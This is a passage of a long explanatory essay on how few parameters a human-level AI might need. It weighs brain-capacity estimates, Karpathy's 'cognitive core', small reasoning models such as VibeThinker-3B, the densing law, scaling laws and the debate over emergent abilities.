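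### What the spare synapses might be for

If an adult stores 10 gigabytes in 100 trillion synapses, each synapse holds less than a thousandth of a bit on average. Carlsmith cites a study that found each synapse can store at least 4.7 bits. At 4.7 bits per synapse, the brain could store about 60 terabytes, and 10 gigabytes would be a tiny fraction of that.

Byrnes offers a few explanations. Some of the brain's machinery is repetitive. For example, the part of the cortex that handles early vision has to learn to detect edges separately for each small patch of the visual field, while an artificial network can use the same parameters for every patch. Synapses also perform calculations as well as storing information, so a fact used in a thousand different calculations might need a thousand synapses. If either explanation is right, an artificial network could need far fewer parameters than the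 brain has synapses.

The brain may need its remaining capacity for learning. In his 2024 corrections, Byrnes says he had not clearly separated the information a system holds from the room it has for more. He now pictures the cortex as containing a small model of the world that the person believes, plus a vast number of odd hypotheses, nearly all false, that the brain tracks in case evidence for them builds up. This would also explain why distillation works, since a developer who has trained a large network can discard the failed hypotheses and fit what remains into a small one.

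That would let a finished network be small, but Byrnes also believes that a human-level AI must keep learning while it works, so it can't discard all its spare capacity. He guesses that the extra hypotheses matter for less than 1% of the brain's activity and that a clever algorithm could therefore set them aside most of the time, but nobody has written such an algorithm yet.

The brain may also be large because it has to learn from limited experience. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger networks need fewer examples. A person learns from a few decades of experience, while DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. One commenter on Byrnes's post argues that the brain can add synapses more easily than it can get more experience, so evolution produced a huge network with little training, while AI developers have plenty of text and so train smaller networks for longer. Byrnes reports a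 similar argument from the researcher Carl Shulman, who says that a brain-sized network would ideally train for millions of years. Byrnes is sceptical, partly because he doubts that scaling laws fitted to language models apply to the cortex. But if the argument is even partly right, a network with abundant data would not need to be as large as the brain.

### The price of compact memory

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, read a draft of Byrnes's post and objected to the idea of compressing the brain's knowledge into a small memory. According to Byrnes, Cannell's objection was that memory and computation trade off, so a very compact memory takes much more arithmetic to use. Cannell thinks training a human-level AI would take about 1,000 graphics processors rather than one, because of the memory it needs, not the arithmetic.

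The trade-off is common in computing. A printed table of logarithms takes up far more space than the formula for calculating them, but looking up an entry is much quicker than working it out. If the brain is like the table, packing its contents into 10 gigabytes would save space but require more computation for every thought. Mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K3 already use more memory to reduce arithmetic in a similar way.

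Byrnes answers that if language models made up for being more compact than the brain by doing more arithmetic, GPT-3 should need much more arithmetic per thought than the brain does. He estimates that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, while a tenth of the cortex, working for the 0.3 seconds that a thought might take, would use 3 × 10¹², or ten times as much. But his figure for GPT-3 looks too low. At 6 FLOP per parameter, a forward and backward pass through 175 billion parameters takes about 10¹², which cuts GPT-3's advantage to a factor of three. Inputs such as the time a thought takes are too rough for a factor of three to count as an advantage. The comparison still counts against the idea that the brain needs far less arithmetic per thought, provided that a pass through GPT-3 does about as much useful thinking as 0.3 seconds of human language processing.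 Byrnes did lower his headline probabilities a little after reading Cannell's comments.

A commenter on the post raised a more practical version of the problem. Graphics cards reach their advertised speed only on dense blocks of numbers, and the brain's wiring is sparse, with most possible connections missing. A card that filled in the missing connections with zeros would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to run a brain-sized network, a thousand times Byrnes's ceiling. Just fetching the synapses from memory would take about 100 RTX 4090s. Byrnes replies that nobody has to copy the brain's wiring synapse by synapse. That seems right, but his 75% then depends on finding a different and much more compact design.

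### Much lower and much higher guesses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks human-level AI needs far less than a gaming PC. In a remark that Byrnes quotes, he says a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He wouldn't be surprised if human engineers, given a hundred or a thousand years, got one to run on a home computer from 1995.

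Byrnes could find no written argument for Yudkowsky's claim. A 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, and he suspects that a mind needs more stored knowledge than that to cope with the world. The chip would also be too slow to make up for missing knowledge by working it out when needed. He mentions another critic's objection that even a few operations on each pixel of live video would exceed the chip's speed, though this matters less for an AI that only reads and writes. Yudkowsky's claim is about the limit of what any design could achieve, so we can learn very little from it about the networks anyone is likely to build in the next decade.

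Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, were at the other extreme. When Byrnes looked in January 2023, the median of their 108 forecasts was that running a human-parity AI would require 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after the first one was demonstrated. Reaching that speed would take about 3,600 RTX 4090 graphics cards. Byrnes thinks the median is too high by a factor of at least 3,000.

The Metaculus forecasters gave a much higher number than Byrnes did, even though their question set a much lower bar than matching von Neumann. Byrnes suspects that they were picturing a 2023-style language model made enormously bigger, while he is picturing a new and more efficient algorithm. If so, both estimates could be right, because the first machine to pass the Metaculus test might be enormous and a later one that does original science might run on a single GPU.

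Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who also advised on Carlsmith's report, has a more concrete reason for thinking that small networks could go far. In 2018 he pointed out that people used to regard chess as a supreme test of intellect, yet a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play it far better than any human. Byrnes checked this roughly. A network of the kind that plays superhuman chess has fewer than 50 million parameters, by his estimate, and a honey bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. (The chess program also searches through many possible moves, so it doesn't rely on the network alone.)

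Christiano points out that chess turned out to be very easy once people designed a computation specifically to play it, and the same might be true of research. He finds it conceivable that a mind no more sophisticated than a crow's, but built for science and engineering, would far outperform people at both. He says that science clearly makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise by playing itself millions of times, which isn't possible for most research. Christiano also told Carlsmith that he expects the brain to devote most of its resources to at least some tasks that it performs with close to maximum efficiency, in which case a small network would not be enough for those tasks.

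### Big brains and small ones

New Caledonian crows make tools out of twigs and leaves, and grey parrots have learned to use words for colours, shapes and small numbers. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, roughly a hundredth of a human one. But *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz and colleagues, 2016) reports that birds pack their neurons very tightly. A raven has about 2 billion neurons and a large parrot about 3 billion, and in the forebrain they have as many as some monkeys with much bigger brains. A brain's weight is therefore a poor measure of its capacity. The birds show that flexible problem-solving can run on about a fortieth of the human number of neurons, but not that anything so small could do work such as writing a legal brief.

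People who believe that scale is what matters can point to the human brain, which seems to have the same design as other primّates' brains but more neurons, and which produced language, mathematics and science. In most groups of mammals, neurons get bigger as brains do, so a brain of twice the weight has far fewer than twice as many neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that primates are an exception, with neuron numbers growing almost in proportion to brain weight. The human brain follows the same pattern, which led her to describe it as a scaled-up primate brain. It has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's.

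This is suggestive, but there is only one such case, and size wasn't the only thing that changed. People also pass on what they learn, so a modern adult draws on thousands of years of other people's work. Nobody can say how much of the gap between people and chimpanzees would remain without that. Elephants also complicate the size argument. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted about 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex has only about a third as many neurons as a human's. The total number of units in an artificial network can likewise mislead if most of them serve some other purpose.

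Among people, the design and the upbringing are much more alike, but brain size still varies a lot, with Carlsmith citing weights from 1,017 to 2,021 grams. People with bigger brains do only slightly better on intelligence tests, which suggests that size doesn't matter greatly at this scale. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies covering more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and test scores, so volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. Nave and colleagues (2019) studied 13,608 British adults and found a correlation of 0.19, or a bit under 4% of the variation, after adjusting for height, sex, age and social background.

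This supports the case for small networks by suggesting that other things matter far more than volume, and that a healthy brain well below the average size can still support a fully capable person. But the largest of these brains weighs only about twice as much as the smallest, and neuron numbers within a species often differ by even less. AI developers compare networks that differ in size by factors of ten or a hundred. In Li's test of obscure facts, doubling a network would add less than a third of the points that a tenfold increase adds. A weak effect of size among people is therefore compatible with a large effect across the sizes that developers choose between.

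## How small a network can reason at the level of a human expert?

Andrej Karpathy thinks a network with about a billion parameters could reason well, as long as it could look facts up. At half a byte per parameter, it would take 500 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. Research groups have built very small networks that do remarkably well at mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. People disagree about how far those results carry over to other kinds of work.

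### Karpathy's billion

Karpathy set out the idea in July 2024. He compared the usual training on internet text to a closed-book exam in reciting arbitrary passages from their first few words, which a network can pass only by memorising an enormous amount. Internet text also contains examples of good thinking, but they are mixed with facts. Karpathy expected that if someone could rewrite all that text into a perfect training set, even GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, would be strong by 2024 standards, though it might forget some facts about chemistry. In 2025 he started calling the goal a "cognitive core" and put its size at a few billion parameters.

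He explained his reasons in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In his view, a network trained on internet text picks up knowledge and also develops general procedures for solving problems, such as spotting a pattern in the examples in front of it. He would keep the procedures and remove much of the knowledge, which he suspects does harm. A network that can remember an answer has less need to work one out, and he thinks this may be why AI agents struggle with tasks unlike anything on the internet. A language model can recite a string of random characters after training on it once or twice. No person could do this, and because people memorise so badly, they have to look for general patterns instead.

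Karpathy also thinks today's networks are large because their training data is terrible. A random document from a training set is more likely to be stock-ticker symbols or spam than a good newspaper article, and the network uses most of its capacity to compress the junk. A network trained on clean data, and probably distilled from a much better model, could be far smaller.

Karpathy's figure of a billion parameters is a guess. Patel asked why the core shouldn't be smaller, since a model with 20 billion parameters already beat the original GPT-4. Karpathy answered that it should surely take "at least a billion knobs to do something interesting". He also wants the core to keep some basic knowledge so that it can think without looking everything up. He was imagining a conversation with a billion-parameter model 20 years from now, so the failures of current models that size don't refute his guess.

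In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke likes the idea but doubts that anyone can separate reasoning from knowledge so cleanly. People learn reasoning techniques from concrete examples and only later apply them more generally. If a network does the same, removing the examples might remove the techniques too. He also cites Anthropic research that found larger models form more abstract concepts. A question about dogs activates only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a large one also has patterns for "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning needs those broader concepts and they don't fit in a small network, a billion parameters won't be enough.

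### Olympiad problems with 3 billion parameters

The best evidence so far for Karpathy's view comes from the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a dense model that Alibaba had trained to write text and code, and trained it further in several rounds.

They first trained the small model to imitate larger "teacher" models. They collected problems with reliable answers, generated variations on them, and had the teachers solve each problem several times. They kept the full written reasoning from each correct attempt, including different routes to the same answer. The small model trained on all of this material five times, then on the hard problems twice more. A problem counted as hard if its solution ran to at least 5,000 tokens and Weibo's earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model failed at least six of eight attempts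 at it.

Next the model practised by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. It wrote several answers to each problem, a program checked them, and training made the successful ones more likely. A problem that the model always or never solves teaches it very little, so Xu and colleagues weighted each problem by

w = exp(−γ × D),

where γ is a positive constant and D measures how far the model's success rate on that problem is from one half. The model practised mathematics first, then programming, then science. Late in the mathematics stage, short correct answers began to earn slightly more than long ones, which discouraged rambling.

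The team then gathered good solutions from all these stages and trained a single model on them, favouring correct solutions that the model was unlikely to write itself. A last round of practice taught it to follow users' instructions more exactly.

Here are some of the results, in per cent, alongside three much larger models:

| Test | VibeThinker-3B | DeepSeek V3.2 (671B) | Kimi K2.5 (1T) | Gemini 3 Pro (size unpublished) |
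|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME26, competition mathematics | 94.3 | 94.2 | 93.3 | 91.7 |
| IMO-AnswerBench, olympiad mathematics | 76.4 | 78.3 | 81.8 | 83.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, programming | 80.2 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 87.4 |
| OJBench, harder programming | 38.6 | 48.4 | 54.7 | 58.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 70.2 | 82.4 | 87.6 | 91.9 |

AIME is an exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, and most students who qualify for it solve fewer than half the problems. A network with 3 billion parameters can therefore do something that very few people can.

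Xu and colleagues also tried using much more computation on each answer. The model attempts a problem 32 times. For each attempt, it picks out five claims the attempt depends on and checks them. The attempt's weight is the share of its claims that pass, raised to the fifth power, so one bad claim in five cuts the weight to 0.8⁵, or about a third. The final answer is the one with the most total weight. This raised the AIME26 score to 97.1 and the IMO-AnswerBench score to 80.6, but GPQA-Diamond only to 72.9, since checking helps little if the model never learned the relevant chemistry.

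The developers made these measurements themselves, and they took most rival models' scores from published reports and leaderboards, where test conditions may have differed. They removed training problems that shared strings of words with the tests, but such a filter can miss a reworded problem. A more convincing result comes from LeetCode, a website that runs programming contests. On contests held between late April and the end of May 2026, only weeks before the report came out, the model's first submission passed in 123 of 128 attempts, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2 and 111 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the 128 attempts cover only 32 different problems, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranks below GPT-5 mini on the same list. I doubt many professional programmers would agree with that ranking, so contest problems are probably a poor guide to programming in general.

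The AIME scores don't separate the models either, because the exam has only 30 problems a year and all four models in the table score within three points of each other. On OJBench, which is harder, VibeThinker trails Gemini 3 Pro by 20 points, almost as much as on GPQA-Diamond. Kimi K2.5 has over 300 times as many total parameters as VibeThinker, but only about 11 times as many active ones.

Xu and colleagues propose the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis to explain their results. It holds that solving a problem with a checkable answer mostly takes search, error correction and combining steps. The same few procedures work on a vast number of problems, so a network can compress them into a small core. Broad knowledge doesn't compress this way, because each unusual fact or concept needs its own space. They conclude that a 3-billion-parameter model can match leading models on some kinds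 of reasoning but can't replace a large general-purpose model.

This fits Li's finding that newer models recall no more rare facts than older ones of the same size. The OJBench result fits less well, because those answers can also be checked and the small model still falls well behind. Size doesn't fully explain VibeThinker's low GPQA-Diamond score, since Qwen3.5-4B is only a third larger and scores 76.2. Some of VibeThinker's weakness in science probably comes from starting with a model built for code.

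### Turning 13 dials

A model can need surprisingly little further training to get better at mathematics. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion parameters and froze all of them. (This is a different Morris from the one who proposed the levels of AGI.) They then added a correction to each of the network's tables of parameters, W:

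W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from breaking W down into its main components, and the P's are fixed random tables. Training changes only the v's, and different parts of the network can share them, so a few numbers can adjust the whole network. Training 13 of them, 26 bytes in total, with reinforcement learning raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%.

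That gain may be overstated, because a table in the same paper lists the untrained model's score as 88.2%, which would make the improvement less than four points. The results on harder mathematics are more informative. Averaged over six tests, the untrained model scored 40.3%, the model with 13 trained parameters scored 50.1%, and a model with all its parameters retrained scored 55.2%. Training 13 parameters therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain from retraining all of them.

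Twenty-six bytes are too few to hold a mathematics course, so the ability must already have been in the 7.6 billion frozen parameters, and the training made the model use it more reliably. Some of that ability may have been memorization, since Morris and colleagues mention evidence that the original training data for Qwen models included similar problems.

Imitation worked much less well with so few parameters, reaching only 83% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues think this is because a model that learns by imitation has to copy every detail of an example, relevant or not, while one that learns by trial and error has less to store because its only feedback is whether the answer was right.

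The result supports Karpathy in one way, since a tiny change can determine whether a network uses a skill. But it doesn't show how many parameters the skill requires. Larger models also needed fewer trained parameters to get most of the benefit. On the same six tests, training 16 parameters gave a 3-billion-parameter model less than a third of the gain from full retraining. The larger network seems to have already had more unused ability.

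### Puzzle solvers with a few million parameters

Two much smaller networks learned to reason, in a narrow sense, without being built on a language model. Both work on ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require almost no factual knowledge, and people find many of them easy.

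*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang et al., 2025) reported that a network with 27 million parameters solved 40.3% of the puzzles in the first version of ARC, more than OpenAI's o3-mini did at the time. The network reads the whole grid at once and produces a complete answer, then repeatedly feeds its work back in and improves it. Its design is loosely modelled on the brain, with one part that updates slowly and another that updates quickly.

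The network scored 32% when ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles, tested it on a hidden set, which is still impressive for its size. ARC Prize then replaced the brain-inspired network with an ordinary one of similar size, which did nearly as well. The repeated refinement mattered far more, especially during training. Most of the performance also came from training on the example pairs of the puzzles the network would later have to solve. When ARC Prize trained it on those pairs alone, its score on the public set fell only from 41% to 31%.

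*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified the design to a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. The network scored about 45% on the first version of ARC and 8% on the harder second version. Doubling the number of layers lowered its accuracy on very hard sudoku puzzles, because with only a thousand training puzzles the larger network memorised more and generalised less.

These results show that a tiny network can carry out a long chain of reasoning if it runs repeatedly on the same problem, and that it doesn't always need a large teacher. But neither network can read a sentence, and unlike a person, each has to be retrained on an unfamiliar ARC puzzle before solving it. They are closer to Christiano's chess program than to an office worker, so the results don't show that 7 million parameters could hold a general reasoner.

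### Half the size every few months

Very small models have improved quickly as a group. Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this with what they call capability density:

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters.

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference family would need to match its test scores. Density is this count divided by the model's actual number of parameters, so a 3-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Among open models, the highest density doubled roughly every three and a half months.

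At that rate, the size needed for a given score falls by a factor of about 11 every year, and a billion-parameter model would match one of today's trillion-parameter models in about three years. Three years after that, a million parameters would be enough, which is hard to believe. The law describes a trend over a couple of years and doesn't predict where the shrinking will stop.

The result also depends on which tests are averaged. Xiao and colleagues used common tests of general knowledge, mathematics and code, which developers work hard to do well on. Density has hardly improved on Li's rare facts. If models halve in size every few months while their scores stay constant, they may well be losing things the tests don't measure.

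### Away from contest problems

The American law school admission test, or LSAT, is a good check on whether small models reason as well as they seem to. It requires no legal or scientific training, so missing facts can't explain a low score. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave 1,037 past questions to eight models that think in writing before they answer. Five leading models got 97% to 99% right, and QwQ-32B, with 32 billion parameters, got 93%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, distilled from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, got 57% and 63%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

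The distilled models had learned to write out reasoning that looked just like their teacher's. In one question about playing cards and paper currency, the 7-billion-parameter model worked through the options in the same careful style but chose one that had nothing to do with the gap in the argument, which DeepSeek-R1 found. Ku also switched off written thinking in two of the leading models. This lowered their scores by at most 8 percentage points, and they still did far better than the small models that used written thinking.

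This is evidence against the view that a few billion parameters are already enough for general reasoning. But both small models are based on models from 2024 and were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, without the long trial-and-error training that VibeThinker had. A newer model of the same size might do much better.

Small models do well at choosing a single action. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (Taheri, Naaman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick the right software tool for a request and fill in its inputs correctly. Qwen-3 4B averaged 94% on one set of requests and 87% on a messier set, and beat GPT-5.2 in every category. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the small model received its tools through the researchers' own prompts while its rivals used their built-in format. But even in the built-in format, Qwen-3 4B beat Claude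 4.5 Sonnet or came within three points of it in seven of the eight categories.

An agent has to make many such choices in a row. If it gets each one right 94% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a 20-step task only 29% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 82%. Real agents can often notice and fix mistakes, but that takes judgement too. V4-Flash fell behind V4-Pro on tasks of this kind, and Xu and colleagues report no results on long agent tasks for VibeThinker.

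System administration is a little closer to ordinary work. In *Toward Agentic SysAdmin*, Frigo, Saladino and colleagues (2026) built six small simulated computer networks and asked ten models questions about them, such as which devices were directly connected or what route a message would take. They tested each model in four set-ups, for 24,000 runs in all, and a program checked each answer against the simulation.

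The smallest model, with 1.2 billion parameters, got fewer than 10% of the questions right in every set-up. Ministral 3, with 14 billion, got 43% when it received all the configuration files at once and 88% when it could choose which files to read and check whether it had enough information. Kimi K2.5's best result was also 88%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model dropped from 34% to 11% when it had to choose files, because it never opened one. Frigo and colleagues conclude that a model needs some minimum capacity before any set-up can help it, and that above this minimum the choice of model matters more than its size.

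One failing model is weak evidence for a threshold at any particular size. All the small models also ran with their parameters compressed to about 4 bits each, which can make the smallest ones less accurate. In Taheri and colleagues' tests, similar compression cut a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 24% to 9%, though models that reasoned in writing, as the 1.2-billion-parameter model did, usually lost much less.

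In one set-up, a 4-billion-parameter model's score also rose from 24% to 77% when an ordinary program selected the relevant files for it. The researchers had written the selection rules themselves, so some of the expertise was theirs. Most of these questions take a model well under a minute to answer. None of the tests measures longer work, such as tracking down a fault that nobody has described properly, which may take a human administrator a whole day.

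### Does a giant have to come first?

Karpathy thinks models have to get larger before they can get smaller, because the internet's junk must first be turned into good training data. There is far too much of it for people to do this by hand, and only a capable model could do it well. He pictures each model helping to prepare the data for the next, until the training set is good enough for a small network to learn from.

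The small language models of 2026 fit this picture. VibeThinker learned from stronger teachers, which Xu and colleagues don't name, and the models that Ku tested learned from DeepSeek-R1. Goedecke explains why distillation can work so well. Ordinary training tells a network only which word came next in a text. A teacher can also supply the probability it gives to every other word, which is a lot more information per example. (VibeThinker mostly learned from its teachers' written solutions instead, which carry less of this information but show how to work through a problem.)

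Researchers trained the tiny puzzle solvers without a larger model as a teacher, so some kinds of reasoning don't require one. But puzzles come with correct answers, and a program can generate endless variations on them. As far as the published record shows, nobody has trained a small general-purpose model to a high standard without help from a larger one at some stage.

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the independent writer Gwern proposes starting with an even larger network. It would be a dense network with more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, trained on only about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by early adolescence. Gwern suggests that people learn from so little text, forget most of it and still generalise better than language models because the brain is enormous for the amount it has to learn.

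Normally such a network would just memorise the text. Gwern's remedy is based on grokking, an effect researchers have seen in small networks that learn arithmetic. At first the network memorises its training problems and fails on new ones. If training continues long enough, with a steady penalty on large parameters, the network sometimes switches from memorised answers to a general method that also solves new problems.

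Gwern wants to cause this deliberately by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Large steps would move the network away from a solution that relies on memorised details, and small steps would let it settle into a better, more general one. A very large network would have more routes between the two. Once it had found the general solution, developers could prune it to a much smaller size and teach it whatever facts it needed.

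The arithmetic is less outlandish than it sounds. A hundred million words is about 140 million tokens, so one pass through them with 100 trillion parameters would take

6 × 10¹⁴ × 1.4 × 10⁸ ≈ 8 × 10²² FLOP.

DeepSeek used more than a hundred times as much to train V4-Pro. Memory would be a bigger obstacle. The parameters alone would fill 50 terabytes at half a byte each, and training needs several times more. Gwern thinks sparsity could undo the benefit of size, so the sparse design that let Alibaba's M6 grow so large may not help.

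He calls the proposal speculative and has run no experiments. The closest support comes from recent work on learning language from small datasets, where larger networks and stronger measures against memorising have brought progress. He also points to people with extraordinary memories who have trouble with abstraction, such as Kim Peek, who couldn't explain many common proverbs. But Peek was born with serious brain abnormalities that could have caused both his memory and his trouble with abstraction, so his case is weak evidence that remembering less improves reasoning.

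Gwern suggests an inexpensive test: train small networks on arithmetic with his unusual schedule and look only at the hardest problems, which expose models that rely on shortcuts. If he is right, these networks would do worse than normally trained ones at first and overtake them later. He also expects that models distilled from today's large ones will keep the large models' odd mistakes, even when they score as well on benchmarks. In that case, developers could keep shrinking models for years without producing one that anybody would trust with an expert's job.

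## What do scaling laws say more parameters buy, and what do critics answer?

The best small models of 2026 learned from much larger ones, so it matters what the larger ones gained from their size. Most of the evidence comes from scaling laws, which predict very accurately how well a network will guess the next token of ordinary text. Critics of scaling doubt that these predictions help much in judging whether a network can do a person's job.

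### Two recipes for a larger model

Researchers use a number called the loss to measure how well a network predicts text. Before each token, the network gives every possible token a probability. If the token that actually comes next had a probability of p, the network's score for that token is −ln(p). The loss is the average of these scores over a lot of text, so a lower loss means better prediction. A network with a loss of 2 typically gives the right token a probability of about 13.5%.

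Kaplan and colleagues trained networks with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens into numbers. With plenty of text to learn from, the loss followed a simple formula:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N cuts the loss by 5%, and multiplying it by ten cuts it by 16%. The trend held over six orders of magnitude, though they noted that it must flatten out eventually. The network's proportions hardly mattered. A very wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48.

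"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also recommended that a developer with ten times as much computing power train a model about 5.5 times larger, on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, and for two years they built increasingly large models while training most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

Earlier advice on how to divide a computing budget between model size and training text was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. A tenfold increase in the computing budget should therefore go to a model about 3.2 times larger, trained on about 3.2 times as much text. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computing budget as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280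 billion parameters. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, over 7 points better than Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with Kaplan's team to how the training runs were scheduled. Developers make each training step smaller as a run goes on, and a model performs best only once the steps are small. Kaplan's team used the same long schedule for every model and measured some losses partway through, which made training on less text look worse than it is. Most of their models were also tiny, and the trend bends slightly as models grow. In a test with 10²¹ FLOP, a 2.8-billion-parameter model sized by Hoffmann's method beat a 4.7-billion-parameter model sized by Kaplan's.

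### Ten times the parameters, twice

The formula in the Chinchilla paper is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a network of limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A and B set how large these two terms are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

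Suppose a developer keeps the text fixed at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, which makes the data term 0.163, and enlarges the network tenfold twice:

| Parameters | Size term | Total loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.354 | 2.21 | 11.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.162 | 2.01 | 13.3% |
| 100 billion | 0.074 | 1.93 | 14.6% |

Each tenfold step divides the size term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2. The first step lowers the total loss by 0.19 and the second by only 0.09. After that, further enlargement could lower the loss by at most another 0.07 unless the developer also found more text.

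Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the published values in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of the dots in a chart, then refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The size term barely changes, and a tenfold enlargement still divides it by 2.2. But the data term at 1.4 trillion tokens falls by more than half, and the best ratio of text to size drops from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla used.

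A more recent proposal, *Skaling* (2026), changes the formula so that the effects of size and data interact. On one large set of training runs, this cut the error in predictions for larger networks by about two-thirds, but on the furthest extrapolations it did hardly any better than the Chinchilla formula.

The formula implies a minimum size for any given loss. With unlimited text the data term disappears, so a smaller network could match Chinchilla's loss if its size term were no larger than Chinchilla's size and data terms combined. The smallest such network would have about 11 billion parameters under the refitted values and about 3 billion under the original ones. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the data, and the gap between them shows how unreliable such a calculation is. A more basic problem is that nobody knows what loss a network needs to reach to do human-level work, so the formula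 can't yet give a minimum size for it.

### What the loss leaves out

The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens in ordinary text take little thought to predict. A model might lower this average by learning where commas go or by learning to finish a proof. A tiny improvement in the loss could therefore hide a large gain in an important ability.

People are also bad at this task. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that people predicted the next token of web text worse than even small language models did. Language models passed people at text prediction years ago without reaching human-level AI, so matching people at this task is not enough.

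Developers now do much of their work on a model after training it to predict web text. VibeThinker-3B, for example, became very good at competition mathematics through trial-and-error practice that was not aimed at improving those predictions.

Still, the loss is a good guide to ability when the rest of the training stays the same. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, and tested them at many points during training. On 12 sets of questions, models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size, so a small model trained on more text could match a large one trained on less. On this evidence, parameters help because they lower the loss, and a developer who can lower it some other way gets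 the same benefit.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Small improvements in the loss sometimes seem to bring entirely new abilities, which gives believers in scale a good answer to the complaint that each enlargement improves the loss by so little. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters but needed 175 billion for four or five digits. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing at any size, and OpenAI's researchers had suggested that GPT-3's design might be to blame. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing at 540 billion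 parameters, without any big change of design.

If abilities do appear like this, testing small models cannot show what a larger one will do. A model that passes the next threshold might have an office worker's skills.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the sudden jumps in ability come from the scoring. Suppose a model has to write a five-digit answer and gets marks only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of a fully correct answer is p⁵. As larger models raise p steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score rises from about 3% to 33% to 77%. The skill improves gradually, but on a graph of the scores the ability to add seems to appear suddenly.

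They tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how many digits were wrong, the jump became a gradual improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more test questions, even the smallest models got a few answers right. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and all-or-nothing multiple choice. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer says that bigger models do perform better, but without the sudden leaps.

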